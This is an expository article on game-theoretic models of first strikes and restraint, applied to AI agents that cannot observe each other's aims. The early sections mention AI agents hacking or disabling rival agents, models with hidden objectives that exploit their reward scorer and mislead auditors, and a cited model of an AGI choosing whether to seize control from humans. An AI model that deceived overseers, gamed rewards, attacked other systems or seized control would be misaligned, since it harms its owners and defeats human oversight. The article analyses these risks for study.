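# Strategic restraint among AI agents that cannot observe each other's objectives

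## The choice between striking and holding back when aims are private

Strategic restraint is an agent's choice not to attack another agent when it could. The choice is hard when the agent cannot tell what the other wants. Suppose two AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision, work for different owners. Each could disable the other, for example by breaking into the machines it runs on, and neither can verify what the other wants. Each agent can strike now, or it can hold back and risk that the other strikes.

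Researchers analyse this choice using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Most research on first strikes concerns states and their leaders, and it began to cover AI agents only recently. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI agents already trade assets worth millions and advise commanders in battle. They expect some future agents to hack others to limit their resources or their capacity to operate. Even agents that serve their owners faithfully can end up in conflict when their owners' interests diverge.

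Even a slight difference between two agents' aims can lead to a bad outcome for both. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that jointly provide a service which is only as good as its worse half. Each agent cares about the overall quality but also gets a small bonus for supplying the lower quality of the two. At any level above zero, each does better by going one step below the other, so the only equilibrium is a service of quality zero.

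### Why an agent's aims are hard to observe

Asking a counterpart what it wants is unreliable, because any agent can easily give a reassuring answer and one with hostile aims has the most to gain from doing so. Models may also misreport their aims without intending to deceive. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detection, put 22 yes/no questions about objectives and trained behaviours to the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and to a version with a hidden objective known to the researchers, which was trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. From this and two other sets of questions, the study concluded that auditors often cannot base a test on a model's own answers without an unacceptable error rate. One possible reason is that the model cannot introspect on how training changed it.

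Inspecting a counterpart's internals requires access, which a rival owner has little reason to give. Auditors who do have access can try mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. How well this works for hidden objectives is disputed. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) supports a pilot of such auditing but argues that there are clear limits on what a pilot could establish at current scale, and it acknowledges more hopeful work. *Pando* (2026) argues that in many tests of these methods the auditor could have got the hidden information by questioning the model, so success in those tests is weak evidence that the methods would work on a model that will not explain itself. This work concerns human auditors who can take their time, and an agent in the middle of an encounter with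 a stranger would usually have less information.

The remaining evidence is the counterpart's record, which may be hard to obtain and, even if complete, would not reveal its objective, because many objectives fit the same behaviour. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) explains this in terms of reward functions, the numerical scores that a model's behaviour tends to maximise. Two reward functions can produce identical outputs during training but encourage very different behaviour once conditions change. A long record of peaceful conduct therefore fits both an agent that favours peace and one that has never been in a situation where attacking would have benefited it.

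An observer can sometimes narrow the range of aims another agent might have. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might still take in a new setting when its past behaviour does not fully reveal its model of the world, including how that model assigns rewards. A range of possible aims is more useful to an agent deciding whether to strike if each aim has a probability.

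### Types, priors and equilibrium

An agent that assigns probabilities to its counterpart's aims faces an infinite regress. What it should do depends on what it believes about the counterpart's payoffs, on what it believes the counterpart believes about the agent's payoffs, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought this regress was the main reason game theory had made so little progress on games whose players do not know each other's payoffs.

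Harsanyi analyzed games in which players don't know each other's aims by rewriting them. In his example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The rewritten game begins with a lottery that sets each firm's costs and finances, and how much each firm learns about the other. Each firm sees only its own part of the draw, but both know the odds. The firms' uncertainty about which game they are playing thus becomes uncertainty about the outcome of a chance event, which game theorists already had methods to analyze. One can also picture the players as drawn at random from populations of different individuals.

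Harsanyi called each possible version of a player a type. A type can cover a player's capabilities as well as its wants. If one side does not know whether the other has a certain weapon, the model can give the other side the weapon in every case but make the unarmed type's payoff for using it so low that this type never does. Uncertainty about capabilities then becomes uncertainty about payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats an AI agent's type as whatever the agent observes at the start and no other agent does: its capability, its goal, and its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deployed it).

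This kind of game is a Bayesian game. The prior is the probability distribution over combinations of types before anyone has observed anything. A strategy is a plan with an action for every type the agent might have been, including the types it is not, because the counterpart does not know which type it faces and has to weigh what each of them would do.

Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, give the standard definition of the solution. For two agents, i and j, and ignoring randomised choices, it comes to this. An agent of type tᵢ first works out P(tⱼ | tᵢ), the probability of each type of the counterpart given its own. It then picks the action a that makes

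Σ P(tⱼ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(a, sⱼ(tⱼ), tᵢ)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over the counterpart's types, sⱼ(tⱼ) is what the counterpart's strategy prescribes for type tⱼ, and uᵢ is agent i's payoff. When every type of both agents is choosing in this way, the two strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

The prior can matter as much as the payoffs. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, an established firm must fight a newcomer or accommodate it, without knowing whether the newcomer is strong or weak. Accommodating is worth 1 in either case. Fighting is worth −1 against a strong newcomer and 2 against a weak one. If both types enter the market, fighting is the better choice only when the probability of a strong newcomer is below one third, so at 0.6 the firm accommodates. However, Harsanyi's lottery requires both sides to know the same odds, and strangers may not share that knowledge.

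### The payoffs and the strike rule

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a simple payoff table for the choice between striking and holding back. The players are the leaders of two countries, who choose simultaneously and only once. Striking might mean entering a disputed territory or buying new weapons. The entries below are the payoffs of the player whose choice is in the row.

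| | Counterpart strikes | Counterpart holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent strikes | −c | µ − c |
| Agent holds | −d | 0 |

If both hold, each gets 0. An agent that strikes incurs the cost c whatever the counterpart does, and also gains µ if the counterpart holds. An agent that holds while the counterpart strikes loses d. Baliga and Sjöström interpret µ and d as the motives of greed and fear, two of the causes of war that Thucydides and Hobbes named. Both agents know µ and d, which are the same for both. Only c is private, so an agent's type is its cost of striking.

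Let p be the probability that the agent gives to a strike by its counterpart. Holding then has an expected payoff of −pd. Striking has an expected payoff of (1 − p)(µ − c) + p(−c), which simplifies to (1 − p)µ − c. Striking is better when (1 − p)µ − c is greater than −pd, that is, when

c < (1 − p)µ + pd.

The right-hand side is the average benefit of striking, weighted by how likely the counterpart is to hold or strike. A strike brings in µ if the counterpart holds and saves the agent from losing d if the counterpart strikes. The cutoff is the value of c at which the two sides are equal. Types with lower costs strike, and types with higher costs hold.

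Suppose an agent has a lot to lose and little to gain, with d = 10, µ = 1 and c = 4. Its cutoff is 1 + 9p, which is less than c when p is below 1/3, so the agent holds in that range. At p = 0.2, for example, holding is worth −2 and striking −3.2. At p = 0.5, holding is worth −5 and striking −3.5, so the agent strikes, even though it would much prefer peace.

In another case, the agent has a tempting target and less to fear, with d = 4, µ = 10 and c = 6. The cutoff becomes 10 − 6p, which falls as p rises, and the agent holds only when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.5 it strikes, because striking is worth −1 and holding is worth −2. At p = 0.8 it holds, because striking is worth −4 and holding is worth −3.2.

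When d is larger than µ, striking becomes more attractive to an agent as its counterpart becomes more likely to strike, and economists call the actions strategic complements. When µ is larger, striking becomes less attractive instead, and the actions are strategic substitutes.

Baliga and Sjöström assume complements in their basic model because conflict destroys value, so an attacker gains less than its victim loses. This seems a reasonable default for states, but less clearly so for AI agents. An agent that its owner can restore from a backup within minutes may lose little when attacked (a small d), and attacking a counterpart that controls a valuable resource may bring a large gain (a large µ). Whether an agent should look tough or harmless depends on whether d or µ is larger.

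### Stag hunt, chicken and prisoner's dilemma

If both agents had the same c and knew it, the table would describe one of three well-known games or a game with no conflict.

| Values | Game | Example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ < c < d | Stag hunt | d = 10, µ = 1, c = 4 | Both hold, or both strike |
| d < c < µ | Chicken | d = 4, µ = 10, c = 6 | One strikes and the other holds |
| c below both µ and d | Prisoner's dilemma | d = 3, µ = 3, c = 2 | Both strike |

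In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Similarly, two agents choosing whether to strike may both prefer mutual restraint, but each prefers to strike if it expects the other to. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes the relation between human authorities and an artificial general intelligence as this kind of game, which it calls an assurance game. The humans either trust the system or try to shut it down, and the system either stays peaceful or seizes control. The game has one peaceful equilibrium and one violent one.

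In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Vonk and colleagues use it for deterrence. An adversary decides whether to attack, and a defender decides whether its threat of retaliation is serious. If neither gives way, both lose 1,000. If only one stands firm it gets 1 and the other gets −1, and if both give way they get 0. These numbers fit the payoff table with d = 1, µ = 1,001 and c = 1,000, and the strike rule then tells an agent to stand firm only if p is below one in a thousand. (The fit is purely arithmetical. The loss of 1,000 comes from the collision, and the large µ is there to cancel it when no collision happens.)

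In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's best choice doesn't depend on what its counterpart does. Conitzer and Oesterheld give a version in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its victim gets 0. Subtracting 3 from every payoff doesn't change the incentives and gives the payoff table with d = 3, µ = 3 and c = 2. The cutoff is 3 at every value of p, which is above c, so both agents strike and get −2 each, although they would each get 0 if both held back.

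If c is above both µ and d, the agent holds whatever it expects.

When costs are private, an agent cannot identify its game in this way. With d = 10 and µ = 1 as before, an agent with c = 4 is a security-seeker, which prefers to hold if its counterpart holds and to strike if its counterpart strikes. The counterpart may also be a security-seeker, in which case the two are in a stag hunt. Or it may have a cost of 0.5, which makes it a committed aggressor that strikes whatever it expects the agent to do. The agent has to choose before it learns which type it faces.

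### What counts as restraint

An agent may hold for reasons other than restraint. It may be too weak to strike, which in the payoff table amounts to a c above both µ and d. It may be indifferent, with nothing to gain or lose from a strike. Or it may be altruistic and count the counterpart's losses as its own, which lowers µ. None of these applies to the security-seeker with c = 4, which can strike, stands to lose 10, and gives no weight to the counterpart's welfare. It holds while p is below 1/3 because it expects to lose more by striking than it would gain.

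*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about states that compete over powerful AI, defines restraint as a state's willingness to refrain from using a decisive strategic advantage in ways that violate another state's sovereignty. The definition therefore applies only to states that are able to attack. An agent's reason for holding back matters because it predicts what the agent will do next. A weak agent may strike once it has become strong. An altruist may keep holding back even when it expects an attack. The security-seeker will strike if p rises above 1/3.

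Strikes also differ in purpose. A pre-emptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that the agent expects at any moment. A preventive strike is meant to forestall a later loss of relative power, and the agent may launch it against a counterpart that has no current plan to attack. Baliga and Sjöström retell cases of both, though they do not separate them. The pre-emptive case is July 1914, when some in the Russian military thought a European war inevitable and feared losing it before they could start fighting. The preventive case comes from Thucydides, where Corinthian envoys reproach Sparta for waiting to fight Athens until Athens is stronger.

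The payoff table covers only pre-emption. Its players move once and simultaneously, so the only danger in holding back is the expected loss pd. A preventive motive requires a second period in which the balance of power has shifted. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a state that may attack another because it fears what the other will do after gaining its advantage. Proof that no attack is under way would reassure an agent considering pre-emption, but it would do little to reassure a state with this preventive motive.

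### Where the probability of a strike comes from

In the worked cases, the agent already had a value for p. But p depends on how the counterpart reasons, and the counterpart is reasoning about the agent. Suppose d = 10 and µ = 1 for both, and each agent's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 15. If the agent expects its counterpart to strike at any cost below 3, then p is 3/15, or 0.2, and the strike rule gives the agent a cutoff of 2.8. The counterpart can do the same calculation. If it expects the agent to use a cutoff of 2.8, its own best cutoff is 2.68, so the agent was wrong to expect 3.

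In the example's Bayesian Nash equilibrium, both agents use a cutoff of 2.5. This is the only shared cutoff consistent with the strike rule, since it makes p equal to 1/6 and the rule then gives 1 + 9/6 = 2.5. A security-seeker with a cost of 4 therefore holds back. The result is sensitive to the prior. If no agent's cost could exceed 9, the same calculation would raise the cutoff until every type strikes.

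## How a few aggressive agents can make every agent strike

In the last example, with costs capped at 9, every agent strikes, even though eight in nine would hold if they were sure their counterpart would hold. The remaining one in nine would strike anyway, and some other agents strike for fear of having met one of them. That makes a strike more likely, which gives still more agents a reason to strike.

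### Schelling's burglar

Thinking of the United States and the Soviet Union, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether a small initial probability of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side came to fear the other's fear. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on, and either may fire in self-defence.

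Schelling asked whether rational agents could fall into this, and in his first model they mostly do not. Each side has some probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by accident, and both sides know both probabilities. Peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A lone attacker gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. (Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the payoff table with c = 1, µ = 0.5 and d = 1.5, so under the strike rule an agent strikes only if p is above one half.) If both probabilities are 0.2, holding is worth 0.64 and striking 0.4, so both sides hold. If both are 0.8, holding is worth 0.04 and striking 0.1, so both strike. If only one side's probability is 0.8, the other side strikes in self-defence, and the first side, knowing this, strikes too.

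The probability of attack therefore either stays where it started or jumps to certainty. It doesn't grow gradually, because both sides can see the same numbers. If a probability of 0.2 is too low to make either side strike, each knows that the other has no reason to strike out of fear, and further reasoning about what each thinks the other thinks doesn't raise the probability.

To get a gradual build-up, Schelling needed agents that become more likely to strike as their fear grows. Nervous people behave this way. So may a government that decides by vote, if its members have different thresholds for attacking. Even a perfectly rational agent will do so if it relies on an imperfect warning system, which can miss a real attack or report a seagull as a bomber. As the agent's fear of attack grows, it will set the system to respond to weaker evidence, which makes an accidental strike more likely.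 Its counterpart then has more to fear and may adjust its own system in the same way. This process may level off or keep escalating, depending on the model's parameters.

### Private costs and the multiplier condition

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, derive the build-up from private information instead. Their model applies the payoff table to two governments deciding whether to acquire new weapons, though they suggest it can also describe decisions to go to war. Each government's cost of striking is drawn independently from a distribution that both governments know, where F(c) is the probability that the cost is c or less. Costs vary continuously from 0 to a maximum, c̄, which is smaller than d.

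Types with costs below µ are committed aggressors, so their share of the population is F(µ). All other types are security-seekers, but even they strike if they are certain the other agent will, because every cost is below d. The spread of costs plays the same role as Schelling's divided voters. When the danger rises a little, a few more types cross their threshold, so the probability of a strike rises a little.

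Because the draws are independent, an agent's own cost has no bearing on what it should expect of its counterpart. All its types share the same p, and the strike rule gives them a single cutoff. If the counterpart strikes at any cost below x, then p = F(x) and the agent's best cutoff is

µ + F(x)(d − µ).

In an equilibrium where both agents use the same cutoff c*, and some types hold, c* must reproduce itself:

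c* = (1 − F(c*))µ + F(c*)d.

Whether such a c* exists depends on the shape of F. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is that

F(c)d ≥ c for every c between 0 and c̄.

An agent with cost c might expect every type with a lower cost to strike and all others to hold. Its expected loss from holding is then F(c)d, while the cost of striking is c. Under the multiplier condition, F(c)d is at least c for every type, so the chance of gaining µ makes striking the better choice.

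Their Theorem 1 states that under this condition universal striking is the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium for any µ above zero, however small. The theorem holds trivially if µ is at least as large as d, because every type is then a committed aggressor. The proof therefore assumes that µ is smaller than d.

Universal striking is an equilibrium, because an agent that is certain of a strike has a cutoff of d, which is above every possible cost. Now suppose there were another equilibrium, in which some types of one agent hold. Those types must see some chance that the counterpart holds, since otherwise they would strike. So both agents have types that hold, and both cutoffs are below c̄. Call the cutoffs x₁ and x₂, with x₁ the smaller if they differ. An agent whose cost is exactly x₁ is indifferent between striking and holding, which means that

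x₁ = µ + F(x₂)(d − µ).

Since x₂ is at least x₁, F(x₂) is at least F(x₁), and therefore

x₁ ≥ µ + F(x₁)(d − µ) = F(x₁)d + (1 − F(x₁))µ.

The final term is positive because µ is positive and some types have costs above x₁, so x₁ is strictly greater than F(x₁)d. This contradicts the multiplier condition, so the second equilibrium cannot exist.

A uniform distribution of costs between 0 and c̄ satisfies the condition, since F(c) is then c/c̄ and c̄ is smaller than d. Any distribution with a concave F, in which low costs are at least as common as high ones, also satisfies it.

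### The spread, round by round

Let d = 10 and µ = 0.4, with costs uniform between 0 and 8. Committed aggressors are the types with costs below 0.4, or 5 per cent of the population. A security-seeker with a cost of 0.6 would hold if it were sure its counterpart would not strike. But it faces at least a 5 per cent chance of a strike, which raises its cutoff to at least 0.4 + 0.05 × 9.6, or 0.88, so it strikes. The same reasoning applies to every type with a cost below 0.88, or 11 per cent of the population. An 11 per cent chance of a strike raises the cutoff again, and each new cutoff is 0.4 plus 1.2 times the previous one.

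| Round | Cutoff | Share of types that strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.46 | 18% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 27% |
| 5 | 2.98 | 37% |
| 6 | 3.97 | 50% |
| 7 | 5.17 | 65% |
| 8 | 6.60 | 82% |
| 9 | above 8 | 100% |

These rounds are steps in an argument, and no time passes between them. Each step rules out holding for more types, given what earlier steps ruled out for the counterpart. After the ninth step, holding is ruled out for every type.

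If aggressors are rarer, the argument takes more rounds but still ends with every agent striking. With µ = 0.04, one agent in 200 is an aggressor, and the cutoff takes 18 rounds to pass 8. An equilibrium in which every type holds exists only when µ = 0, because then there are no aggressors to start the spread.

Every agent, even an aggressor, would do better if both agents held. If 5 per cent of agents are aggressors, about 90 per cent of encounters (0.95²) are between two security-seekers, who attack each other.

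This is the Hobbesian trap. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* and elsewhere that people without a common authority would fight even if most of them preferred peace. His reason, which Baliga and Sjöström (2024) quote in *Causes of War*, was that "though the wicked were fewer than the righteous", nobody can tell them apart, so everyone has to be on guard. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who modelled the problem as a stag hunt, attributed such spirals partly to irrationality, since rational players who know they are in a stag hunt should be able to hold. Theorem 1 shows that rational players can fail to hold when each has a small doubt about which game the other is playing.

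How often this happens is hard to establish, because a war between frightened security-seekers and a war started by an aggressor can look much the same afterwards. The First World War is the standard example of the trap. But as Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge in *Causes of War*, the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany sought territorial and commercial expansion, and the debate over its motives shows how hard such motives are to discern.

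### Where the spread stops

The proof requires enough types just above each cutoff for the spread to continue. If low-cost types are scarce, the spread can stop.

Suppose d is still 10 and costs still range from 0 to 8, but F(c) = (c/8)². High costs are then more common than low ones, and only a quarter of agents have costs below 4, compared with half in the uniform case. To keep the share of committed aggressors at 5 per cent, µ has to rise from 0.4 to 1.79. The multiplier condition fails for every cost between 0 and 6.4. For example, if all types with lower costs struck, a type with a cost of 4 would lose 2.5 on average by holding, while striking would cost it 4.

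The rounds begin as before. The first cutoff is 1.79, and the next three are about 2.20, 2.41 and 2.54. But the steps shrink, and the cutoff never gets past 2.79. At that value about 12 per cent of types strike, including the 5 per cent who are aggressors and another 7 per cent who strike because of them. Every type is then doing the best it can given what the others do, so no more types switch to striking.

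The shape of F makes restraint possible in the second case. That case also has a larger µ, but this works against restraint because it makes striking more attractive. If µ had stayed at 0.4, committed aggressors would be only 0.25 per cent of the population, and the cutoff would settle at about 0.43, where 0.29 per cent of agents strike.

It does not guarantee restraint, however, because universal striking is still an equilibrium in the second case. An agent that is certain of being struck has a cutoff of 10, and no cost exceeds 8. There is also an unstable equilibrium in between, with a cutoff of about 5.01, where 39 per cent strike. If agents expected slightly more striking, the rounds would lead to universal striking, and if they expected slightly less, to 12 per cent. Agents who could all do well by holding may therefore still strike if they expect others to.

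Adding little more than one percentage point of committed aggressors may also be enough to turn a population in which 88 per cent of agents hold into one in which every agent strikes. The equation for c* has a solution below 8 only while µ is at most 2. At µ = 2, committed aggressors are 6.25 per cent of the population and a quarter of all types strike. If µ rises any further, the only equilibrium is for every agent to strike. An observer who saw only how many agents held would have no warning of this change.

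A second thing that can stop the spread is a supply of types that never strike. Baliga and Sjöström allow for these in *The Hobbesian Trap* by letting some costs exceed d. Such a type holds even against a certain strike, so p can never reach 1, and with uniform costs the only equilibrium has the cutoff

µc̄ / (c̄ − (d − µ)).

The cutoff in the earlier example, with costs up to 15, settled at 2.5 because a third of the agents had costs above d = 10.

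### When agents have similar costs

Independent draws are a strong assumption. Baliga and Sjöström defend it by pointing out that much of the cost of acquiring weapons is specific to a country or its leader. One leader may value the prestige of nuclear weapons or need to please a particular constituency, and another may have better uses for the money. But some costs are correlated. A new technology may lower the cost of attack for both sides.

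Suppose that both agents have the same cost and each observes it with a small error, as in the games that van Damme and Carlsson introduced in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). Let d = 10 and µ = 1, and let the true cost lie anywhere, including below 1 and above 10. An agent that reads a cost below 1 strikes whatever it expects its counterpart to do. If an agent's reading is just above 1, its counterpart's reading is about as likely to be lower as higher, so the counterpart strikes with a probability of at least about one half. At p = 1/2 the cutoff is 5.5, well above the agent's reading, so the agent strikes too. The same argument then applies to slightly higher readings, and can be repeated for higher ones still.

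Holding spreads downward in the same way. An agent that reads a cost above 10 always holds. If its reading is just below 10, there is about an even chance that its counterpart holds, so p is at most about one half and the agent holds too. The two processes meet at 5.5. In general, as the errors shrink, the rule tends to

strike if c is below (µ + d)/2.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, work through the original example with two investors. Investing pays θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0. Each investor sees θ with a normally distributed error. The only strategy that survives the elimination argument is to invest when the reading is above one half. If investing stands for holding and θ for (c − µ)/(d − µ), this is the strike rule again, with θ = 1/2 corresponding to a cost of (µ + d)/2.

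The rule selects the risk-dominant action, a concept introduced by Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the better choice for an agent that thinks its counterpart is equally likely to take either one. With c = 6, holding against such a counterpart is worth −5 and striking is worth −5.5, so the agent holds. If its errors are small, it can also be nearly certain that its counterpart will hold, because a reading near 6 is well clear of the cutoff.

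If costs were instead independent and uniform between 0 and 8, with the same d and µ, every type would strike, including the agent with c = 6. That agent could not infer from its own reluctance that its counterpart was reluctant too, as it can when their costs are nearly the same.

The inference does not always prevent a strike. An agent with c = 4 can be practically certain that its counterpart's cost is also about 4 and that neither of them is an aggressor, and still strike. The possibility of readings at which an agent would always strike is enough to cause this, however far the actual reading is from them. Morris and Shin describe this as a "grain of doubt" with large consequences, and note that van Damme linked it to Schelling's chapter.

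Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a more pessimistic result. In their model, two countries are unsure whether military technology favours attack, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, or defence, which puts them in a stag hunt. Each sees a noisy signal of which it favours. In one version, a country with a high enough signal is certain that the game is a stag hunt, and with a higher one it is also certain that the other country is certain of this. But at some level of "certain that the other is certain", the certainty fails. The only equilibrium is for both countries to defect at every signal. Unlike in the investment example, no signal makes cooperation the better choice regardless of what the other country does, so there is no signal from which restraint could spread. In the simplest versions, mutual defection is also risk-dominant in the stag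 hunt, as it is for the agent with c = 4. Acharya and Ramsay argue, however, that similar results can hold without risk dominance when the signals are less symmetric.

When agents' costs are correlated but not nearly identical, the effect of correlation is ambiguous. Baliga and Sjöström (2007) identify two opposing effects in *Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information*, a draft about players with private levels of hostility. Correlation makes an agent expect a counterpart like itself, which reduces uncertainty and makes it easier for several equilibria to coexist. But it also makes less hostile types less pessimistic about their counterparts, which steadies behaviour around a single cutoff.

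### A few types, or many

Striking spreads only if each group of strikers frightens the next group into striking, so a wide gap between the groups' costs can stop it. Suppose that 5 per cent of agents are committed aggressors and the other 95 per cent are security-seekers with a cost of 4, with d = 10 and µ = 0.4 as in the first example. The 5 per cent risk raises the cutoff to only 0.88, which is below 4, so the security-seekers can hold. They would have to strike only if aggressors made up more than 37.5 per cent of the population.

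This is the situation in political scientist Andrew Kydd's arms-race model. His *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (2011, first published in 1997) examines when security-seekers can reduce suspicion by not building weapons. Baliga and Sjöström observe that Kydd's states come in a small number of discrete types, so security-seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, give a version with two types. A "bad" type always strikes. A "normal" type gets 1 from mutual restraint, 0 from mutual conflict, g from striking alone and −l from being the lone victim. Normal types can hold in equilibrium if and only if the probability of a bad type is at most

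(1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

In the payoff table's notation, this is (c − µ)/(d − µ), the value of p at which the strike rule leaves an agent with cost c indifferent. Mutual striking is also an equilibrium, whatever the probability, so low mistrust makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

The two models imply very different things about how often real conflicts involve an aggressor. In the uniform example, about 90 per cent of conflicts involve none. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that Kydd, using a one-shot model, concluded that tragic spirals between security-seekers were probably a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves.

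The outcome depends on whether there are agents of nearly every degree of reluctance, which does not require a literal continuum. An example is a population of 20 types, each making up 5 per cent, with costs evenly spaced from 0.2 to 7.8. With d = 10 and µ = 0.4, only the first type is an aggressor, but the cutoff of 0.88 brings in the second, the next cutoff of 1.36 brings in the third, and so on until all 20 strike. An agent that knows only that aggressors are rare therefore cannot tell whether restraint is safe.

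The trap requires agents to be quite unsure how much their counterpart would dislike a fight, so restraint can survive a little uncertainty. If nearly all costs lie in a narrow band well above µ, the multiplier condition fails and, for small enough µ, some types can hold. Baliga and Sjöström make this point to reconcile their theorem with Harsanyi's earlier result that equilibria of a game with known payoffs survive small independent uncertainty about those payoffs.

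### When one side's preferences are known

The spread also depends on each agent being unsure of the other's cost. In the uniform example, everyone strikes. Suppose now that one agent's cost is 4 and that this is common knowledge, meaning that both agents know it, both know that they know it, and so on. The counterpart's cost is still private.

There is now an equilibrium in which the known agent holds and so does every counterpart that is not an aggressor. The known agent faces only a 5 per cent chance of a strike, and its cutoff is 0.88, well below its known cost of 4. Its counterpart can work this out and so does not expect a strike. The same applies whenever the known cost is at least 0.88, as it is for 89 per cent of agents. In that equilibrium both agents hold in about 85 per cent of encounters, where before they never did.

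The agent whose objective is known still cannot tell whether its counterpart is an aggressor, and it loses 10 in the 5 per cent of cases where it is. The gain comes from removing the counterpart's fear, which had been its main reason to strike. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that the trap requires mutual distrust. They also find that when aggressors are rare, messages that do not themselves change payoffs can sometimes stop fear from spreading.

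### Moving in turn

So far both agents have chosen without seeing the other's move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also let one agent move first and the other respond. If the second agent sees the first hold, it can conclude that the first is normal, since bad types always strike. A normal first agent can therefore secure peace with a normal counterpart by holding, while striking would only provoke a strike in return. With g = 0.5 and l = 1, normal agents can hold in the simultaneous game if the probability of a bad type is at most one third. If the second agent never misreads the first move, the limit in the sequential game is one half, and below it universal striking is no longer an equilibrium.

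Misreading reduces this advantage. If the second agent mistakes restraint for a strike 10 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about 44 per cent. With a 30 per cent error rate, the limit is about 29 per cent, lower than in the simultaneous game. The model also assumes that the victim of a first strike can still hit back with full effect. If a first strike disables its victim, the first mover faces no retaliation, and moving in turn no longer discourages strikes.

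Schelling also tried a sequence of moves, with a chance of irrational attack at each turn. The result was again all or nothing, but the chances accumulate. With a 10 per cent chance per turn, the risk over seven turns is 52 per cent, above the limit of one half in his first example. An agent that faces seven such turns will therefore attack at once, though it would hold if it faced only six.

### Defences other than attack

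In the payoff table, an agent can protect itself only by striking. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström attribute this to a first-strike advantage. A lone attacker is more likely to win the war, so an agent that expects an attack can improve its odds by attacking too. Without that advantage, a security-seeker would gain nothing by pre-empting.

A defence that reduces d can therefore also reduce the number of agents that strike. In the uniform example, suppose better protection cuts the loss from 10 to 6 and changes nothing else. Types with costs between 6 and 8, a quarter of the population, now hold even if they are certain to be struck. The formula from *The Hobbesian Trap* gives a cutoff of 1.33, so the share of agents that strike falls from all of them to one in six. Protection has this effect only if it brings d below the highest cost, which is 8 here. If the loss fell only to 8.5,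 every agent would still strike in the only equilibrium.

Schelling concluded that an agent can make itself safer by improving its enemy's alarm system at its own expense, or by visibly weakening its own capacity for surprise. In his first example, an agent strikes if the chance of an unprovoked attack is above 0.5. If a warning system catches 60 per cent of surprise attacks, a lone attacker's expected gain falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the agent strikes only if that chance is above 0.8. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

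## When a tough opponent is a reason to back down

Fear spreads from a few aggressors to everyone else only if d is larger than µ. If µ is larger, as in chicken, the effect is reversed. The cutoff in the strike rule can be written as

µ − p(µ − d),

which falls as p rises. A likelier strike reduces the agent's chance of gaining µ by more than the avoided loss of d can make up for.

### Holding out of fear

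Suppose µ = 10, d = 4 and costs are uniform between 0 and 12. The cutoff is then 10 − 6p. If the counterpart uses the same cutoff, p is the cutoff divided by 12. The only cutoff that satisfies both equations is 6.67, so about 56 per cent of agents strike.

| Cost of striking | Share of agents | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 33% | Strike whatever they expect |
| 4 to 6.67 | 22% | Strike, but would hold if a strike against them were certain |
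| 6.67 to 10 | 28% | Hold only from fear |
| Above 10 | 17% | Hold whatever they expect |

*Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) calls types with costs between d and µ opportunistic because they want to do the opposite of what their counterpart does. An agent with a cost of 8 would gain 2 by striking a counterpart that was sure to hold. In the equilibrium, striking is worth −3.6 to it and holding −2.2, so it holds. It does so only because its counterpart seems dangerous, and it would strike if p, the probability that the counterpart strikes, fell below one third.

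If no agent feared a strike, 83 per cent would strike. Fear lowers this to 56 per cent, but both agents still hold in only 20 per cent of encounters. One strikes and the other holds in 49 per cent, and both strike in 31 per cent.

Agents can reach this equilibrium by ruling out choices, as they did when fear spread, but they now do so from both ends of the range of types. Types below 4 always strike and types above 10 always hold, so p must lie between 1/3 and 5/6. The cutoff must then lie between 5 and 8, so types below 5 also strike and types above 8 also hold, which narrows the range of p. Repeating this step puts the cutoff between 6 and 7.5, then between 6.25 and 7, and the ranges converge on 6.67.

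Extra aggressors also have a muted effect. If committed aggressors replaced 10 per cent of these agents, the cutoff for the rest would drop to 6.48. The total share that strikes would rise to 59 per cent, rather than the 60 per cent it would reach if the others did not react.

### When there is only one equilibrium

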